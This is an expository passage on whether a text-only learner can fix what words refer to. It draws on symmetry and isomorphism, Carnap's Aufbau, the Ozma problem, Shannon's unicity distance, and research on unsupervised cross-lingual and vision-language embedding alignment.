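So far the learner has had only one text. The learner might instead have two patterns to compare, such as texts in two languages, or a text and some record of the things it describes. If the patterns are isomorphic, the learner can try to match them item for item. Sometimes only one matching works, and then the pattern alone settles which item goes with which.

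### Three points

Two points can swap places without changing the distance between them, so the smallest useful example has three points. Let A and B be 3 cm apart, B and C 4 cm apart, and A and C 5 cm apart. Suppose someone draws a second triangle with the same distances and gives its corners new names. To match the triangles, we must pair the corners so that all the distances agree. B is opposite the 5 cm side, so its partner must be opposite the 5 cm side of the second triangle. We can identify the partners of A and C in the same way.

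Other triangles leave more freedom:

| Distances (cm) | Exchanges that leave all distances as they were | Ways to match an identical triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | none | 1 |
| 3, 3, 5 | swapping the two ends of the 5 cm side | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3 | all five rearrangements of the corners | 6 |

The exchanges in the middle column are symmetries, meaning that each takes a structure onto itself, preserves every recorded relation and moves at least one item. As the table illustrates, two isomorphic structures S and T can be matched in exactly one way if and only if they have no symmetry. If there are two different ways to match S with T, going from S to T by one and back by the other gives a symmetry of S. Conversely, if S has a symmetry, applying it before matching S with T gives a second way to match them.

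Whether a structure has a symmetry depends on which relations we record. If we record only whether two corners are more than 4.5 cm apart, A and C become interchangeable even in the first triangle. Measurement error has a similar effect. A triangle with sides of 3.0, 3.1 and 5 cm has no symmetry, but someone whose ruler is accurate only to 0.2 cm can't tell the two shorter sides apart.

The Rome and Oslo example has a symmetry of this kind. An unlabeled drawing of it would have two dots for the cities, two for warm and cold weather, and a line from each city to its weather. Swapping the two cities and also swapping the two kinds of weather leaves every line in place, so there are two ways to match the drawing with the words, corresponding to Languages 1 and 2. Adding an arrow from the larger city to the smaller one would help only if the learner already knew which word went with the arrow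 and in which direction to read it, which is again Newman's point about relations.

Large, irregular structures rarely have symmetries. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that if we toss a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to join them, the chance that the resulting network has any symmetry approaches zero as the number of points grows. A language has tens of thousands of words with very uneven relations, so we might expect it to have few symmetries. But the relations in a language or in the world aren't set at random, and some parts may be more regular than the whole.

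### Carnap's railway map

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that science could identify things entirely by their place in a structure. In his 1928 book *Der logische Aufbau der Welt*, he illustrated this with a railway map of Europe and Asia (quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau*). The map shows stations as points and the track between them as lines, but it has no names and isn't to scale. Carnap asks whether someone who inspects the actual railways could work out the name of every point.

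We start with the biggest junctions. There might be twenty where eight lines meet. For each of these, we count the stations along every line before the next junction, which gives eight numbers. Two junctions will hardly ever have the same eight numbers. If they do, we compare their neighbouring junctions by how many lines meet there, whether they connect directly to each other, and how many stations lie between them. Once we have identified the junctions, we can find most of the smaller stations by counting along the lines.

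The method fails where the network has a symmetry. If two villages each lie at the end of a one-stop branch line from the same junction, we can't tell them apart by counting. Carnap would add further relations, first from geography and then from the rest of science. If two places matched in all of these too, he held that they would not differ objectively. A traveller could not distinguish them by saying "I am here and not there", because someone just like him in the other place would say the same.

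Unlike a text-only learner, Carnap's inspector can look at the railways and knows that the lines on the map stand for track. If he didn't know what the lines stood for, he could match the map equally well with a canal system that had the same connections.

### Left and right

Swapping left and right preserves all distances, so it is a more serious candidate for a symmetry of the world. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, asks how an intelligent being in a distant galaxy could know which way to turn at the order "Right face!" if it can neither see us nor receive any object from us. The science writer Martin Gardner called this the Ozma problem in 1964, after an early search for radio signals from other civilisations. In the same year, according to Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II*, the physicist Richard Feynman presented a version to students at Cornell as a telephone conversation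 with a Martian. We can't solve the problem by saying that the human heart is on the left, because life on another planet may have developed the other way round.

Physicists long assumed that no experiment would help either, since every process they knew could equally well happen in mirror image. In 1956 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested this assumption for the weak interactions, which cause some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues tested it by lining up the spins of radioactive cobalt nuclei and counting the electrons that flew out in each direction. When the nuclei spin counterclockwise as seen from above, more electrons go down than up. A mirror beside the experiment would show the nuclei spinning clockwise with more electrons still going down, which does not happen in nature.

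We could therefore ask the being to repeat the experiment, tilt the apparatus until most of the electrons fly towards its feet, and then turn its body the way the nuclei spin, which would be to the left.

A lecturer in Caltech's *Alumni seminar* described a catch. He imagined telephoning a being with instructions for building a model man. The being will put the heart on the left if it is made of matter, as we are, but on the right if it is made of antimatter. Swapping left with right and matter with antimatter together is a symmetry of the cobalt experiment, much like swapping both the cities and the weather. In 1964, physicists discovered that some rare particle decays break even this combined symmetry, so further instructions could in principle let the being work out which kind of matter it is made of.

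All these solutions require someone who can do experiments in our universe. A text-only learner can read about Wu's experiment but can't carry it out. In a mirror-image universe, people's hearts would be on the side we call right, but they would call that side "left", and their physicists would write the same textbooks as ours.

The learner can still tell the *words* "left" and "right" apart, because English texts often mention that most people are right-handed. It could use this to match "left" with "gauche" in French, although it couldn't tell which side either word refers to.

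### Red and green

Philosophers have discussed a similar exchange of colours since John Locke suggested in 1690 that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Suppose we record only how similar hues look to one another, and twelve hues lie at equal steps around a circle. Turning the circle by any number of steps, with or without flipping it over first, keeps all the similarities the same, which gives 24 ways to match the circle with itself.

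Recording lightness rules out most of the possible matchings, because a strong yellow is much lighter than a strong blue. If the hues on both sides of the color circle darken at the same rate from yellow to blue, only two matchings remain. One changes nothing, and the other swaps red with green while keeping yellow and blue in place.

Actual colours are less regular than this circle. People can distinguish more steps between some hues than between others, and English has a common word for light red, "pink", but none for light green. Swapping red and green would therefore preserve the pattern only approximately at best, so a learner with enough text could match English colour words with Spanish ones. An exchange of colour *experiences* would go undetected only if it preserved all these irregularities.

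Carnap hoped to identify entire senses by their structure. He argued that sight is the only sense with five dimensions, two for a position in the visual field and three for the hue, saturation and brightness of the colour there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this failed because Carnap's system contained only finitely many experiences, and any finite collection has dimension zero by the standard definition. Every sense therefore had the same dimension, even though sight and hearing differ in structure. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb later showed that a different notion of dimension, together with a different starting point, solves the problem.

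### How much text does it take?

If two patterns have no symmetry, there is only one exact match, but a learner may need a lot of data to find it. In 1949, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much coded text a code-breaker needs. His method applies to the simplest codes, which replace each letter with another one throughout a message.

There are 26! such codes, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying the key takes about 88 bits. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English letters are much more predictable and carry only about 1.5 bits each. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the *redundancy* of English.

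Redundancy is what exposes a wrong key. There are 2^(4.7n) strings of n letters, but only about 2^(1.5n) of them are plausible English. A wrong key turns the message into a more or less random string, which looks like English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2n). The expected number of wrong keys that pass this test is therefore about

2^88 × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88 − 3.2n)

With 20 letters, about 17 million wrong keys still produce plausible English. The expected number falls to one when the message has 88/3.2, or about 28, letters, a length Shannon called the *unicity distance*. With 40 letters, it is about one trillionth. The calculation is approximate and assumes that the code-breaker can try every key, and a message of 28 letters can't reveal the code for letters it doesn't contain. But the calculation shows how quickly pattern can rule out a very large number of keys.

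The code-breaker succeeds because he already knows what English looks like. Someone who knew no English and had no English text to compare the message with couldn't recognise the right key.

Shannon's formula also assumes that wrong keys produce nonsense, so it doesn't apply when the pattern has a symmetry. Choosing between Languages 1 and 2 takes just one bit, but every sentence makes sense in both.

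### Dictionaries without translations

Two human languages differ in much more than which words they use for the same things, and their words don't correspond one to one. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) mentions Spanish "dedo", which covers both fingers and toes. At best, the patterns a learner finds in the two languages are nearly isomorphic.

Researchers compare languages by expressing the distributional hypothesis geometrically. A program gives every word a *vector*, a list of numbers that marks a position in a space with many dimensions, and places words that occur in similar contexts close together. The positions are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space would change them without changing the distances and angles between words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that these spaces had similar shapes in different languages. Using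 a small dictionary, they learned a transformation that mapped the words of one language to their translations in another.

In 2017 and 2018 several groups matched words across languages without a dictionary. One of their methods trains two neural networks against each other. The first rotates the English space, and the second learns to tell the rotated English vectors from Spanish ones. When the second network can no longer tell them apart, the two sets of vectors roughly coincide, and the nearest Spanish word to each English word is its likely translation.

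Other methods did not use the competing networks. Dar (2025) points out in *mini-vec2vec* that many of these early systems relied on information beyond the shape of the space, such as how often each word occurs or words that both languages share. One restarted 500 times to avoid getting stuck in a bad match.

These systems worked much worse for some pairs of languages than for others, and researchers attributed this mostly to differences between the languages. Vulić and colleagues tested another explanation, that the spaces for some languages were poor because the programs had too little text to learn from. They used starting dictionaries of 1,000 or 5,000 word pairs, so their experiments show how well the spaces *can* match, but not whether a learner could find the match unaided.

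Vulić and colleagues scored each match by how high the correct translation came in a ranked list. A system scores 1 if the correct translation always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Spanish scored 0.572 against English with the full Spanish Wikipedia. With a sample as small as the Quechua one, about 400,000 words, Spanish scored 0.037, slightly below Quechua's 0.054.

One test matched a complete English space with a space built from a smaller sample of English text. The program matched common words perfectly only when the sample had a million sentences, and rarer words only when it had five million. Both spaces were English, so differences between languages can't explain the failures with smaller samples. With too little text, the distances between words are probably too imprecise to tell the words apart, just as the ruler can't separate sides of 3.0 and 3.1 cm.

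The amount of text was only part of the explanation. Basque trailed Spanish by 0.291 with full Wikipedias. Vulić and colleagues reduced this to 0.129 by giving both languages equal amounts of text on similar topics and removing word endings. The same treatment reduced the gap between Bengali and Tamil only from 0.152 to 0.121. Part of the remaining gaps may reflect differences in how the languages work.

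### Translating between models

Matching whole passages is harder than matching words because there is no fixed list of passages. An *embedding model* is a program that assigns each passage a vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Two such models usually place the same passage at unrelated positions, so the vectors from one are useless to someone who has only the other. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that translates between two models' vectors without any examples of the same passage encoded by both.

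For each pair of models, vec2vec learned from a million short passages in one model's vectors and a different million in the other's. The passages came from a collection of people's questions and answers from Wikipedia. The system sends vectors from both models into a shared space and out again, and its training enforces four requirements:

- Translated vectors should be impossible to tell from the target model's own vectors.
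- A vector that goes into the shared space and straight back should return unchanged.
- So should a vector that the system translates into the other model's space and back.
- Passages should be as similar to each other after translation as they were before.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on new passages in batches of 8,192. They counted a translation as correct if the target model's closest vector in the batch came from the same passage. Three of the five main models shared an architecture, and their vectors were so alike that this test was easy even without translation. Between models with different architectures, untranslated vectors almost never matched the right passage, while vec2vec was correct for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair.

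For one pair, accuracy fell from 91% to about zero when Jha and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve similarities. This fits the triangle example, where only the distances distinguish the corners. Accuracy also fell to about zero without the requirement that translating a vector there and back return the original.

They report the best of several training runs for each pair. In a separate check, 14 of 15 runs between related models reached 80% accuracy, but only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models did. Someone with no known pairs would need another way to recognise a successful run. The system also needs plenty of data. In another test, accuracy was still 81% when one model supplied only 50,000 vectors, but it fell to 1% with 10,000.

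It worked well on most tweets, although it had not been trained on any. On medical records, accuracy between models with different architectures ranged from 1% to 60%. With a model that had also been trained on images, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%, even though the test passages were all text.

Dar's mini-vec2vec finds the match with much simpler means, and its steps resemble Carnap's search for the big junctions:

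1. Sort the passages in each model's space into 20 clusters and measure how similar every cluster is to every other.
2. Find the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible pairings, so the program searches for a good one instead of trying them all.
3. Repeat this 30 times, since any single attempt may go wrong, and describe each passage by its similarity to the clusters.
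4. Pair each passage with the average of the 50 passages in the other space whose descriptions are most like its own.
5. Find the rotation that best fits these rough pairs, then use it to find better pairs, and so on.

The program used 60,000 passages, of which Dar kept 8,192 for testing. It was correct for 96% to 100% of the test passages. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took between one and seven days on a graphics chip. For one pair of models, the program often settled on a worse match when it used 20 clusters, with an accuracy of about 90%. Using 30 clusters made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

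Jha and colleagues see their results as strong evidence that models trained on the same task and the same kind of data converge on a universal structure. The two systems do show that text models with different designs share a great deal of structure. But for both sides of every match, the systems learned from passages in the same English collection, so the tests don't show how well either system would match texts by people who write about different things.

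### What a match leaves open

A learner who has correctly matched "cat" with "gato" knows that the words play the same role in English and Spanish, but not what they refer to. If the same relabelling swapped cats with cherries in both languages, "cat" and "gato" would both refer to cherries. As long as speakers' habits carried over too, the texts and the match would stay the same. The match would also still be a correct translation, because the two words would still refer to the same things as each other.

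A perfect match can also be a bad translation. Suppose another community writes about Rome and Oslo with the names "x" and "y" and the predicate "calid". "x is calid" and "y is not calid" are as common in its texts as "a is warm" and "b is not warm" are in Language 1, so a learner will match "a" with "x". But the new language may follow the pattern of Language 2, with "x" naming Oslo and "calid" meaning cold. The learner would then have translated a name for Rome as a name for Oslo.

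Dictionaries made from English and Spanish text avoid this kind of mistake because speakers of the two languages share a world and say similar things about it. That is a good assumption, but the match between the texts doesn't show that it's true.

Matching two languages is more useful to someone who already understands one of them. Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to translate the vectors of 50 Enron emails into the space of a model they had access to, and then used an existing tool to turn those vectors back into rough English. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails. People can understand these reconstructions because they know what the English words refer to. A text-only learner doesn't already understand any language, and matching English with a thousand others would only give it more words that could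 be reinterpreted together.

Carnap met the same obstacle in the *Aufbau*. He built his system on a single basic relation, which holds between two experiences when someone remembers the earlier one as similar to the later. Near the end, he tried to define this relation purely by its structure, as the one that satisfies a sufficiently rich law. He realised that this would not single it out, because exchanging the experiences produces other relations that satisfy the same law. He therefore added that the relation must be "founded", meaning that the experiences it connects have something in common that a person can experience. Carnap wanted to count "founded" as a term of logic, but it fails the logician Alfred Tarski's later standard because it can apply to one relation and not to another with the same structure.

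## Can words be matched to images without labelled examples?

A learner who matches English with Spanish only connects words to other words. If it also had a large collection of photographs, it could try to match words to images. A learner can match two patterns without being given any links between them if they have the same structure and that structure has no symmetry, because then only one matching fits. Bender and Koller thought matching text to photographs would fail because nothing in their photograph test links the two. Their argument therefore depends on how similar the patterns in text are to the patterns in pictures.

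### A radio with a camera

A 2023 reply to Bender and Koller argues that a learner can probably work out what words refer to from text alone. The world is fairly stable and people everywhere talk about it, so it should leave much the same pattern in every language and in what we see.

The reply illustrates this with a radio tuned to a talk station, to which its builder has added a single-pixel camera and a program that finds patterns in speech. Over the years, the program detects that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, while the contexts of "yellow" and "turquoise" differ a little. Its arrangement of colour words comes to resemble the way people perceive colours. The camera supplies an arrangement of the colours themselves, and the radio can match the two arrangements unless the colour terms lie at equal distances from each other on a sphere.

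That exception is too narrow, because even one symmetry, such as swapping red and green on the regular colour circle, prevents a unique match. The radio would succeed only because actual colours are less regular.

There is some evidence that text contains such an arrangement. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that language models arranged colour terms in nearly the same way as standard models of colour perception. Liétard and colleagues reported in the same year that larger language models arranged place names more like a map than smaller ones did. But most words lack the obvious geometry of colours and places.

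The 2023 reply therefore adds an experiment with a wider vocabulary. It uses BERT-Large, a language model trained on about 3.3 billion words, and ResNet152, an image-recognition model. BERT-Large represents words as vectors, and ResNet152 does the same for pictures. A linear map, which can rotate, stretch and shear a space, then maps the picture vectors into the word space. For 68% of the test concepts, the right word was among the 100 closest of 79,059 candidates. A random choice of 100 words would include it about 0.13% of the time.

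But the experiment fitted its map on pictures paired with the right words, and only the test pictures were new. It shows that the two spaces have a similar structure, but it doesn't show that a learner could find the match without labels. ResNet152 had also learned from photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories, which gave it more help than unsorted photographs would have.

### Matching ten kinds of picture

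Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to find the match without labelled pairs. They averaged the vectors of all the pictures in a class, such as cats, and did the same for several phrases naming the class. Let Xᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture classes i and j, and Yᵢⱼ the similarity between names i and j. A pairing π gives picture class i the name π(i). The program looks for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch, for instance

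Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It uses only similarities within each space and never compares a picture with a word.

Suppose there are three classes, with these similarities:

| | Between pictures | Between names |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| dog and plane | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| cat and plane | 0.1 | 0.2 |

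The correct pairing has a mismatch of 0.02, counting each pair of classes once. Swapping the names "dog" and "plane" raises the mismatch to 0.72, but swapping "cat" and "dog" raises it only to 0.06. The program can therefore easily tell an animal from a vehicle, but small errors in the similarities could make it confuse cats with dogs.

Ten words can be paired with ten classes of images in about 3.6 million ways, and a computer can check them all. The best vision model matched 80% of the classes correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With a different language model, it matched all ten correctly on CINIC-10, which has the same classes. A random pairing would get 10% right on average, and most of the 32 vision models did better than that.

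The program has to find the best pairing, because a good one may still be mostly wrong. In a comparison of search methods on ten classes, the two methods that always found the best pairing matched every class correctly. Two others stopped at worse pairings and matched an average of 34% and 38% of classes correctly.

Checking every pairing is impossible for larger sets, but Schnaus and colleagues developed a method that could find the best pairing for up to 40 classes and prove that it was the best. They also reported accurate matches for sets of fewer than 40 classes. However, they had chosen these sets from 100 classes by using the true pairing to find classes whose similarities agreed well across the two spaces, which a learner without labels couldn't do. They described matching arbitrary large sets as an open problem, and noted that symmetries and abstract ideas such as freedom of speech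 would make it harder.

Even the ten-class tests gave the program some help, because the photographs had to be grouped by class before it could average them. In another test, the program sorted the photographs into ten clusters by itself and then matched the clusters with the ten names. The best combination of models labelled 51% of the photographs correctly, against 10% by chance. This test still supplied the ten names in advance.

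### How similar are the two structures?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their vectors converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If the hypothesis is true, blind matching should become easier as models improve, until symmetries are the only remaining obstacle.

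To test it, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the picture's own caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With k neighbours, the score for item i is

sᵢ = |Nₖ(picture i) ∩ Nₖ(caption i)| / k

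where Nₖ is the list of neighbours and the vertical bars count the items that appear in both lists. The researchers know which caption belongs to which picture, but use this only to calculate the score.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an agreement of 0.135 for one pair of models on the same 1,024 items, meaning that the two lists of ten shared 1.35 items on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They argue that even this modest agreement is misleading. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. In a very large one, the vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

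When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008, still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. The size of the collection can't explain the drop by itself, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score stays stable if the lists grow with the collection so that they always contain 1% of it. The researchers conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

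On a collection of photographs with captions of up to 500 words, longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. This agreement was 83% to 92% as high as agreement among vision models on a measure that mainly reflects broad patterns, but only 51% to 58% as high on a measure that compares the complete ranking of similarities.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, attribute the difference to the data. They found two city photographs, one captioned as a street with red buses and the other as an old building at night. A vision model gave the photographs a similarity of 0.96, but the captions had a similarity of 0.44. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the captions had a similarity of 0.97 and the pictures −0.06. In COCO, a large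 collection of photographs with human-written captions, image similarity and caption similarity differ by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

They also tested analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. In many language models, the vectors for these words satisfy, approximately,

v(king) − v(queen) = v(man) − v(woman)

Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map can carry every concept to its exact counterpart only if all such relations in the first space also hold in the second. They collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. The language models placed the right answer among the ten closest concepts more than 75% of the time, while the vision models did so less than 45% of the time. Analogies between countries and cities are probably among the difficult ones for vision models, because a few photographs of Paris and France show little about how the two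 are related.

Gideoni and colleagues expect these differences to persist however large the models become, because captions leave out much of what pictures show, and pictures can't show everything that words express. This is good evidence against complete convergence, but a learner only needs the correct pairing to fit better than the wrong ones. It does in the example of the cat, dog and plane, even though the similarities there also disagree slightly. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial alignment is likely.

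### Do better language models see more alike?

Huh and colleagues also reported that more capable language models matched vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that this trend levelled off for recent models when they measured capability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. With a million items and lists of ten, the trend disappeared.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues think the captions are part of the reason (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026). They compared 21 language models' scores on a general-knowledge test with how closely each model agreed with a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. It rose to 0.66 on a collection with long, careful descriptions, and was still 0.59 after a language model shortened them to about a tenth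 of their length. The quality of the captions therefore seems to matter more than their length.

The two papers agree on how close language models and vision models are now, but disagree about whether progress in language models still brings them closer. Herbst and colleagues mostly used 1,024 items and lists of ten, so they measured the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues also found. Their best pairs of text-only and image-only models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

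### When would the structures be identical?

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that convergence would be complete under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of inputs that count as two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. Training brings the vectors of each pair together, and a second requirement stops the model from giving every input the same vector.

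The proof is short:

1. Suppose the world has a finite number of states. A text or picture g(z) shows each state z, and different states always look different.
2. A model f gives the observation g(z) a vector, so it also gives one to the state itself, h(z) = f(g(z)).
3. The training objective depends only on which states form pairs, how often they do so, and what vectors they get. Using text instead of pictures only renames the states.
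4. If the text model and the image model learn from the same pairs of states, they are therefore solving the same problem. If its solution is unique apart from rotations, their vectors differ only by a rotation Q:

f_text(g_text(z)) = Q f_image(g_image(z)) for every state z

"Rotation" here includes reflections. The theorem establishes that the two structures are isomorphic, but it doesn't provide a way to find the rotation Q. Balestriero and LeCun show that the averages and correlations of unpaired vectors can't determine Q. If the vectors have k dimensions, k suitable pairs of matching texts and pictures are enough to find it. Finer details of the shape formed by the vectors can determine Q without any pairs, but only if that shape has no symmetry.

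The theorem doesn't contradict the evidence from Gideoni and colleagues, because it assumes that every text determines the complete state of the world. A caption that mentions a bird but not its surroundings fails this condition. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all the theorem's assumptions.

The text models also have to be trained on data that shows which texts describe the same scene. The largest has 109 million parameters and was trained on three texts for each of 940 million web images. It scored 0.184 on the original test with 1,024 pictures. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154, and a next-word model trained on the same texts as the 109-million-parameter model scored 0.111.

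However, a captioning program had generated two of the three texts from the images. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with paraphrases of each image's original accompanying text, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Much of the agreement therefore seems to have depended on using captions generated from the images.

### Matching tens of thousands of pictures

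In October 2026, Schnaus and a partly different group of colleagues published a method that finds the rotation at a much larger scale. It first matches clusters in the two spaces, then refines the match. Balestriero and LeCun tested it with pictures from one half of a set of COCO photographs and captions from the other half, so no picture had its own caption among the texts.

They then measured the result on 40,504 new pictures with captions. The error is the average share of captions that end up closer to a picture than its own caption does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also used the match to name the ten kinds of thing in CIFAR-10:

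| Text model | Error | Correct on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, 109 million parameters | 0.018 | 86.0% |
| Next-word model of the same size, same texts | 0.287 | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 0.018 | 83.4% |
| CLIP's text model, trained on 400 million images with text | 0.006 | 84.0% |

The small next-word model failed in half of its runs. Qwen3-8B did about as well as the JEPA on these two measures. But on a test with a hundred classes, its first five answers included the right name 47.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the JEPA.

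Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that this kind of search is unreliable. They paired seven versions of vision models with three text models and ran each pair five times. In 68 of the 105 runs, the error was above 0.05, which they counted as a failure. A failure may go undetected, because the quantity the search maximises can be high even when the matches are wrong.

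Pooling the models solved most of this problem. All the vision models process the same pictures, so their vectors can be matched by picture, and the text models' vectors can likewise be matched by caption. The program combines the vectors on each side and looks for one rotation between the two pools. This requires no picture paired with a caption, yet it eliminated the failures and reduced the average error from 0.146 to 0.010. For one difficult combination, pooling without any pairs did slightly better than the ordinary search with 1,000 known pairs.

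An error of 0.010 means that about 400 of the 40,504 captions are closer to a picture than the right one. On ten image-recognition tests, average accuracy rose from 10.9% to 19.6%. The match therefore usually leads to the right region but often not to the right item. We would expect this if Koepke and colleagues are right that agreement is stable for the nearest 1% of items and breaks down for smaller fractions. The broad pattern is enough to find the rotation, but the rotation can't recover details that the two spaces arrange differently.

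These results make the 2025 conclusion that large-scale matching was unsolved out of date, at least for collections like COCO. But people wrote COCO's captions specifically to describe its photographs. Most writing doesn't describe what the writer is looking at, and nobody in these studies matched ordinary books with unrelated photographs. One of the text models Yin and colleagues used had also been trained on sentence pairs that included COCO captions.

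### Pizzas and elephants

Two other experiments start with labelled examples but test whether the match extends to concepts missing from those examples. Their conclusions appear to be opposite.

Gideoni and colleagues connected a language model to a vision model trained only on images, then trained the combined model on images with text. They removed from this training data every example that mentioned certain concepts, such as pizzas and umbrellas, although each model had already learned these concepts separately. The combined model, which had 7 billion parameters, named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when it was trained on the full data. For a much smaller model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

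Some of the larger model's mistakes were close. It described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, and an umbrella as a colourful kite.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how models turn their internal states into words. For each word t, they calculated the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word:

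vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

Here uₜ is the vector the model uses to score the word at the end of its calculation, and J describes how small changes at an earlier stage affect the final state on average. A rotation between the directions of two models was fitted using known words, then tested on other words.

In one test, researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of a dog photograph in a second model, which answers questions about pictures. The second model then identified an elephant. When the researchers applied this kind of change to only one half of a picture showing two objects, the model named the new object in that half 92% of the time. But the second model had been trained on pictures with text, which could explain why the two models' representations matched so well.

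Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never processed any text. The rotation worked both ways for all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, but weakly. A direction from a language model had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and the reverse transfer had 20%. About two-thirds of the effect also went to related classes. The intended class gained more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Vision models that had not learned to sort pictures into named categories showed no such match.

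Gideoni and colleagues take the failures as evidence of misalignment, while Murphy and Brostow take the transfer as evidence of convergence. Their different methods may explain much of this difference. Training a connection to produce captions does not specifically reward preserving information about pizzas if no caption mentions them. A rotation, by contrast, preserves the angles between all the vectors it is applied to, including those for concepts it was not fitted on. In both experiments, broad information about a new concept transferred better than the exact concept.

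### What a complete success would show

If later methods could match every concrete word to the right pictures using only ordinary text and unlabelled photographs, a learner could count the jumping dogs in Bender and Koller's test. Bender and Koller would then have been wrong that unlinked text and photographs don't give a learner enough information. The learner would still rely on the assumption that similarities in how people write correspond to similarities in what a camera records.

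That assumption matters in the Rome and Oslo example. Suppose a photographer takes unlabelled pictures of both cities. The pictures are the same whichever language the people speak, so they don't make either language more likely.

Now suppose the photographer takes more pictures of Rome, and "a" is the more common name in the text. A learner that pairs the most photographed city with the most common name will match "a" to Rome. This is correct in Language 1 but wrong in Language 2, whose speakers write more about Oslo.

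For real languages, it's reasonable to assume that similar interests guide what people write about and what they photograph, and the experiments support this for everyday objects. Blind matching can therefore show that a learner with ordinary assumptions finds the usual meanings of words, but not that the assumptions were unnecessary.

A learner with only text cannot match words to images this way, because it has no images whose structure it could compare with that of the words. Its text may include physicists' discussions of the wavelengths of red and green light, but the words in those discussions belong to the same structure as the colour terms, and a relabelling can change what all of them refer to together. Text can still teach a model how words relate to each other, so that if it later gets a camera, it needs few or no labelled examples to match words to images.

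The octopus has slightly more than text, because he also notices when the messages arrive. If he has a sense of time, he could learn that one greeting comes only in the morning, or that certain words become common in winter. A language model that receives the same messages without timestamps doesn't have this clue.

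## Does data from outside language remove the ambiguity?

A learner can't tell from text alone whether it is reading Language 1 or Language 2, but with one labelled photograph it could. If the learner can tell pictures of Rome from pictures of Oslo, a picture of Rome captioned "a" rules out Language 2. A word whose referent the learner gets from outside the text in this way is an *anchor*. A few anchors remove much of the ambiguity when the text already supplies a lot of structure, although it is disputed whether a picture can supply a referent at all.

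### What an anchor does

Suppose a learner has n words and n objects, and knows only that each word names a different object. It can pair them in n! ways. Once it learns k anchors, which are words matched to their objects, (n − k)! pairings remain. With ten words, three anchors reduce the possible pairings from 3,628,800 to 5,040. The learner needs nine anchors, one for almost every word, to narrow the pairings to one.

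An anchor can settle what more than one word refers to when the relations among the words match the relations among the objects. Only relabellings that preserve those relations then remain, so the anchors just have to break the structure's symmetries. Each anchor divides the number of remaining relabellings by the number of items that could still have taken its place. In the triangle with sides of 3, 3 and 5 cm, two relabellings remain, counting the one that changes nothing. An anchor at either end of the 5 cm side leaves only that one, because the two ends were interchangeable. An anchor at the third corner rules out neither relabelling, because the distances had already identified that corner.

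The circle of twelve evenly spaced hues shows how large the saving can be:

| Anchors | Pairings if nothing is known about the hues | Pairings that preserve the spacing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 479,001,600 | 24 |
| one | 39,916,800 | 2 |
| two, opposite each other | 3,628,800 | 2 |
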